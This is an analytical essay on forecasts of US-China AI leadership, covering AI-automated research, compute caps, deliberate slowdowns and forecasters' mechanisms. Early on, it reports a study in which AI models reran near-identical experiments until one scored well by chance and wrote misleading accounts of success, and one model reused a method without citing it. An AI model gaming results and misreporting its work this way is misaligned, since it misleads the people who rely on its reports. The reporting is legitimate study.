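In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether AI could do the whole job, whereas METR measured people working with AI. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method for the later stages of training and 3,000 hours of chip time each, then asked each model to invent a better method without internet access. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

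Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the gain at 15% after correcting for that. The gain most likely came from older techniques that Sol already had access to. Fable 5 produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups misleadingly implied success.

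Newer models, which had probably been trained on the paper, did better but still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reimplementing the method from memory, without citing its source. So implementing a known idea was still difficult, even without having to come up with a new one.

One training method is a small sample, and Owen and Bye expect quick progress. Their result is compatible with METR's, since a tool can make people much faster without being able to replace them, but it means that L in the equation does not yet grow in step with A. People still choose the ideas and check the results, and a company that wants more such people still has to hire them.

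### Compute and harder problems

Davidson, of Forethought, divides the loop in which AI improves AI into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson judges that the evidence strengthens the case for the first link a lot, but for the other two only a little. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps, but it doesn't test the moderate view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson thinks it is still uncertain whether an explosion of progress will happen.

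A cap on the pace of progress would limit the advantage a lead gives. If progress could never run at more than five times today's pace, a six-month lead would never amount to more than two and a half years of progress at today's pace. That would be a large military and commercial advantage, but far smaller than the 40-fold gap in the table, and it would last only while the leader stayed six months ahead.

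Some discoveries may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need ever larger training runs to find them. Faster AI research might not speed up other work. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress usually think the need for data from outside AI research, which no amount of computing can replace, will hold AI back in other fields. A country could then have a runaway lead in writing training code but only a modest one in designing drugs or running factories.

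### Leaders may choose to slow down

A leader that takes self-improving AI seriously also has a reason to delay it, because such a system could become dangerous before anyone knows how to control it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable, which directly slows the use of AI to improve AI.

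Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate may be so low because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. By that estimate, the United States would lose almost none of its lead.

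A longer slowdown would use up more of the lead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. Under such an agreement, the lead would depend on what the two governments negotiated and could verify.

### Which historical mechanisms would the loop change?

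Slow institutional decay would matter much less if AI were improving AI. Olson's lobbies and Chaney's religious scholars needed generations to gain influence, while the AI Futures Project expects the decisive period to last a year or two. A shortage of young computer scientists in 2030 would hardly matter if AI were doing the research by 2028. High salaries would also stop being a handicap. The 1993 model of learning by doing would apply less well, because AI systems doing research could work on an unfamiliar method as readily as on the old one.

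Local resistance to data centers could matter more, even though it is slow to organize. If chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments, the country loses more progress each time a town refuses a data center than it would have before.

Leaks would become more dangerous, because a thief with enough chips and the stolen weights of an AI that does research could start the same loop of self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues expect that China will probably be able to steal the recipe for training such a system, and perhaps the weights too. Automation would put most of what the leader knows in one file, though it could also reduce leaks through employees, because fewer of them would know the methods and be able to take them to a competitor.

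Centralization would be harder to avoid. Thousands of copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, so they would be less likely to catch a bad idea than the same number of people who disagree with one another. If one company pulled far ahead, its managers alone would choose what the country researched, and Forethought's routes to a permanent lead require a government or small group strong enough to control what AI companies sell. Mokyr and Huang blame that kind of control for stopping invention in China. But they were writing about human inventors, who could be frightened, bribed or driven abroad, and AI researchers might keep inventing under a ruler humans would have fled.

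## Do forecasts of national AI leadership account for these mechanisms?

Most published forecasts of which country will lead in AI are based on chip supply and on how quickly Chinese companies can copy American models. Forecasters rarely give probabilities, and some use "leadership" to mean something other than having the best models.

### What do forecasters predict?

The cybersecurity company Recorded Future concluded in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) that China was "unlikely to sustainably surpass" the United States by 2030. The company uses "unlikely" as American intelligence agencies do, to mean a 20–45% chance, so its forecast implies a 55–80% chance that the United States will avoid a lasting loss of first place to China.

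That range assumes that American AI development keeps its pace, a condition the analysts state in a footnote. Elsewhere they list things that could slow it, including cuts to public science funding, visa restrictions, tariffs and a Chinese attack on Taiwan. They also expect the spread of AI to determine which country gains most from it, but can't tell which country is ahead in spreading it.

In October 2026 analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence predicted that China would lead 8 of 17 key industries by the end of 2030, including large language models. For language models they expect joint leadership, in which American models may keep a narrow edge at the frontier while China does best in cheap AI. But Chinese coverage, such as 凤凰网's *彭博行业研究：中国AI大模型将在2030年引领全球* (2026), ran under headlines that Chinese models would lead the world. The analysts also think Chinese AI companies won't make profits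 until their price war eases, according to 凤凰网's *美媒最新研究报告称2030年中国将在8大关键产业领先全球* (2026). A long price war would leave those companies less money for chips.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, not which country will lead, and it gives no probability that the United States will keep its lead. China appears in its work as a rival that might steal American models or agree to a slowdown. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in 2025, Chinese companies pool their research in a state-backed project, and China steals the weights of a leading American model. The story then splits depending on whether the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer.

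The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard within a year. Its *AI predictions for 2027* counts this as a hit because Kimi K3 took first place on Arena's web development board in July 2026. But its earlier *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that a "narrow subtask win" would not be enough, and by that standard the prediction had not come true. Its reviewers have graded 33 of their 69 predictions since 2018 as hits, and none of their nine for the coming year concerns which country leads.

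Expert panels could supply better probabilities, but no major panel seems to publish a regular forecast of which country will lead in five or ten years. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts asked when machines would outperform people at every task, but not where those machines would be built. The prediction market Polymarket has run questions on which company's model will rank first on Arena at the end of a given month. Adding up the prices for Chinese companies gives a probability that one of them will rank first, but only on one leaderboard and a few weeks ahead. SCSP, a Washington think tank, rated both the current position and its direction as "contested" in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a judgment that almost no later event could contradict.

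### Which mechanisms do they include?

The most detailed forecast comes from Anthropic, which described two possible worlds in Anthropic's *2028* (2026). The first table compares the five predictions.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Horizon | Probability | Main drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The US leads by 12–24 months, or China stays a few months behind and gains through wider use | 2028 | None, two scenarios | Chips, distillation, adoption |
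| Bloomberg Intelligence | Joint leadership, with China first in language models as an industry | End of 2030 | None | Cheap AI, software skill, research spending |
| AI Futures Project | A US lead of months, at risk from theft or a slowdown | 2027 onwards | None for the lead | Self-improving AI, compute, theft |
| Recorded Future | China does not lastingly pass the US | 2030 | 55–80% | Funding, regulation, talent, diffusion, models, compute |
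| State of AI Report | A Chinese model tops a major leaderboard | October 2026 | None | Small gaps, timing of releases |

In the second table, "modeled" means that the predicted outcome depends on the mechanism. "Mentioned" means that the forecaster brings it up but the prediction does not depend on it. A dash means that news coverage of the forecast does not make clear whether either label applies.

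| Forecaster | Threatened interests | Centralization | Factor prices | Change of technology | Knowledge networks | Breadth of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mentioned | Mentioned | Modeled | Absent | Modeled | Modeled |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | – | – | Modeled | – | – | Mentioned |
| AI Futures Project | Mentioned | Modeled | Modeled | Mentioned | Modeled | Mentioned |
| Recorded Future | Mentioned | Modeled | Modeled | Mentioned | Modeled | Modeled |
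| State of AI Report | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |

These ratings are judgments about prose, and another reader might move a few of them by one step. Still, forecasters pay most attention to chips and leaks, which they can measure now and which explain much of the current gap. They pay least attention to threatened interests and to a change of technology. Recorded Future says new architectures could overturn its forecast but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

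Forecasters who consider centralization usually treat it as a strength. In *AI 2027*, China catches up partly by pooling its companies, and Anthropic fears a "whole-of-nation push" to adopt AI. Mokyr and Huang would expect centralization to hold a country back once it has to make its own advances.

Recorded Future describes a project the Chinese government announced in 2021 to put data centers in western provinces with plenty of energy. Reasoning models then increased the value of data centers close to users. By 2025 the project had probably created an oversupply of computing in rural regions, and Chinese data centers were reportedly using only about 20% of their capacity.

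### Anthropic's two scenarios

In its paper of 14 May 2026, Anthropic argues that chips matter more than any other input, and cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese companies have stayed close partly through talent, but also by smuggling chips, renting them in foreign data centers and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies stop these practices, Anthropic says, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead".

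In the first scenario, governments act, and China can't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, governments don't act, and Chinese models are a few months behind but spread quickly through China's economy and army and through poorer countries. By most estimates, Chinese models are already about half a year behind, so the gap in the second scenario is close to today's. According to the paper's introduction, China could overtake the United States, but China doesn't have the best models in either scenario.

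A lead of 12–24 months is plausible if the controls work. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Suppose, as before, that compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold. If Chinese companies learned every American method immediately, an 11-fold gap would leave them about 12 months behind (ln 11/ln 12 years). If they learned each method only when they matched the model that used it, they would be about 21 months behind (ln 11/ln 4 years).

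Centralization could halve these figures. If China put all its compute into one project while three American companies divided theirs equally, the largest Chinese runs would be 3.7 times smaller than the largest American ones, instead of 11 times, and the lag would be 6–11 months. Anthropic does not consider this case, although a government facing a long lag would have a strong reason to centralize.

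Locking in a lead is harder than reaching one. The first scenario depends on controls lasting until 2029 or 2030, and a new American president takes office in January 2029. The controls also require the cooperation of allies such as the Netherlands, home to the dominant maker of advanced chipmaking equipment. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips abroad, but the Senate had not passed the bill when Anthropic published its paper.

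Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic transition. It calls resilience important but says "we won't focus on it in this essay". So unemployment, protests and elections do not affect either of its scenarios. The first scenario also assumes that the best researchers will keep moving to the United States.

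Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back companies whose cheap or free models compete with its own. A law against distillation would protect its products, and government promotion of American AI abroad would help it find customers. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and the compute arithmetic supports part of it. Anthropic quotes Chinese executives who say chips are their main constraint, but they have an interest too, since they want to buy American chips.

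### Ding's reply

About two weeks later, Jeffrey Ding replied in his newsletter, ChinAI. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* lists seven assumptions that he thinks Anthropic failed to support. The most important is that powerful AI will take effect almost as soon as it exists. Anthropic wrote that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". But Ding found that electricity changed armies over decades, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than weapons.

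Ding gives a recent example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. Their job changed to designing environments and feedback for AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. He argues that if a small team at an AI company has to reorganize this much, an army or an economy will take far longer.

He also disputes that China would make better use of equally good models than the United States would. China has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud computing. He does not think the world will divide neatly into an American and a Chinese system, because the American company Perplexity already offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

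The disagreement about speed affects policy. If AI takes ten years or more to change national power, export controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own chips and supply chains. Ding's other criticisms are weaker. He mocks Anthropic for moving the arrival of transformative AI from 2026–27 to 2028, but the company wrote that it expected such systems "to have arrived" by 2028, which is compatible with arrival in 2027. On distillation, he mostly raises the side effects of a ban and Anthropic's own copyright settlement, neither of which shows how much distillation helps Chinese companies.

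A reader who admired Ding's book replied under the article that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time and, apart from one sentence, had dismissed the possibility that AI could improve itself. This objection is stronger now than it was in the spring, because METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

Faster improvement does not refute Ding's point about reorganization, but reorganization takes much longer for some uses than for others. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with the help of Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Finding flaws in software requires little reorganization, so even a lead of a few months could matter a lot in hacking. In factories or army logistics, a rival might catch up before the leader had gained much from its better models.

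### Can a two-year forecast ignore slow mechanisms?

Anthropic could defend its omission by pointing out that lobbies, schools and habits change too slowly to matter by 2028. If resistance at home slowed American progress by another 2 percentage points each year while China kept its pace, the United States would have lost 0.01t² years of progress after t years.

| Length of forecast | Slowdown by the end | Progress lost |
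|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 2 weeks |
| 10 years | 20% | 1 year |
| 30 years | 60% | 9 years |

A two-year forecast can safely leave out this kind of resistance, because the two-week loss is far smaller than the error in any estimate of the current lag. But the loss grows with the square of time and would erase a six-month lead in about seven years. Using a two-year forecast to argue that a lead will become permanent therefore relies on an omission that is reasonable only over two years.

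Institutions can also act suddenly. A court ruling, a national limit on large training runs or a financial crash could slow the leader within months. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* includes financial risk and worker displacement among the dimensions of the US-China competition. Even a two-year forecast should include a small probability of a large loss from such shocks.

### What does leaving out a shock cost?

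Take 80%, the top of Recorded Future's range, as the chance that the United States keeps its lead if nothing goes badly wrong at home. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 15% chance of an institutional shock, after which the chance of keeping the lead would be only 40%. The overall chance is then

0.85 × 80% + 0.15 × 40% = 74%.

The forecast falls by only six points, but the chance of losing the lead rises by 30%, from 20% to 26%. That increase matters to a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for second place.

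The effect grows with the length of the forecast. If the risk of such a shock were 15% in every two-year period, the chance of at least one in ten years would be 56%. A ten-year forecast that started at 80% would then fall to about 58%, assuming that a second shock did not lower it further.

A fair forecast also has to include shocks to China. If there is also a 15% chance that China suffers a shock instead, such as a political crackdown on its AI companies, and this would raise the chance of American leadership to 95%, the overall forecast would be 76%. The two risks do not cancel, because a forecast that starts at 80% has more room to fall than to rise.

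Subtracting six points for politics counts the same risk twice if the forecast starts from the historical rate at which countries have lost first place. That rate already includes the effects of wars, bad laws and entrenched interests on past leaders. The subtraction makes sense for forecasts that start from compute, as Anthropic's does.

### What should forecasts of two, ten and thirty years include?

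The table suggests where each mechanism belongs and one thing a forecaster could track for it.

| Mechanism | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened interests | Only as a shock | Yes | Yes | Share of planned data center capacity that governments refuse or delay |
| Centralization | Only as a shock | Yes | Yes | Number of independent companies within six months of the country's best model |
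| Factor prices | Yes | Yes, but the effect may reverse | Little | Compute available to each country's largest developer |
| Change of technology | Little | Yes | Yes | How fast rival methods improve for a given amount of compute |
| Knowledge networks | Leaks and theft | Also migration | Also education | Time from the release of a new method to the first foreign copy |
| Breadth of use | Little | Yes | Yes | Share of workers in firms that use AI, from the same survey question in both countries |

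In a two-year forecast, compute and leaks deserve most of the attention. Chip production alone would be a poor indicator of a country's compute, because Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. The State of AI Report predicts that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model within the next year. If that happened, forecasters should immediately reduce the lead they expect, and reduce it further if the thieves had enough chips to use the model for research.

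Resistance from threatened interests has started to produce measurable events. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centers would sway some American elections in 2026. Its reviewers graded this as partly right because critics of data centers had won primaries but the effect on the November results was not yet known. Election results are a weaker indicator than the amount of data center capacity that is refused approval, since a politician can oppose data centers in a campaign and then approve them in office.

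Over ten years, every mechanism in the table could change the result, and slow-moving indicators become more useful than the latest benchmark. In *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, Fortune reporter Rogelberg (2026) highlighted two such indicators from Stanford HAI's annual report: the fall in experts moving to the United States and China's lead in installing industrial robots. Fewer arrivals should hardly affect American AI by 2028, because most researchers already there stay, but a decade of fewer arrivals would. Robot installations are a rougher guide to the spread of AI, because many factory robots repeat fixed movements without using AI.

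Indicators help only if the forecaster says in advance what reading would change the forecast. For example, Anthropic's first scenario requires China's lag to grow from about six months in mid-2026 to at least 12 months in 2028. If governments tightened the controls and the lag grew steadily, it should be around nine months by mid-2027. If it were still near six months despite tighter controls, that would be good evidence that compute matters less than the company thinks.

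A thirty-year forecast should give little weight to who owns the most chips today, because if chips last five years, both countries will have replaced theirs about six times by then. It should start instead from how often leaders have lost first place. At the yearly rate since 1700, the United States would have an 81% chance of still leading in technology generally after thirty years, with a plausible range of about 46% to 97%. If AI brings a new industrial revolution, counting by revolutions instead of years puts that chance at 40%. Schools, immigration and the concentration of power could also affect these chances, but nobody has measured their effects well enough to justify adjusting any of the figures by more than a few percentage points.
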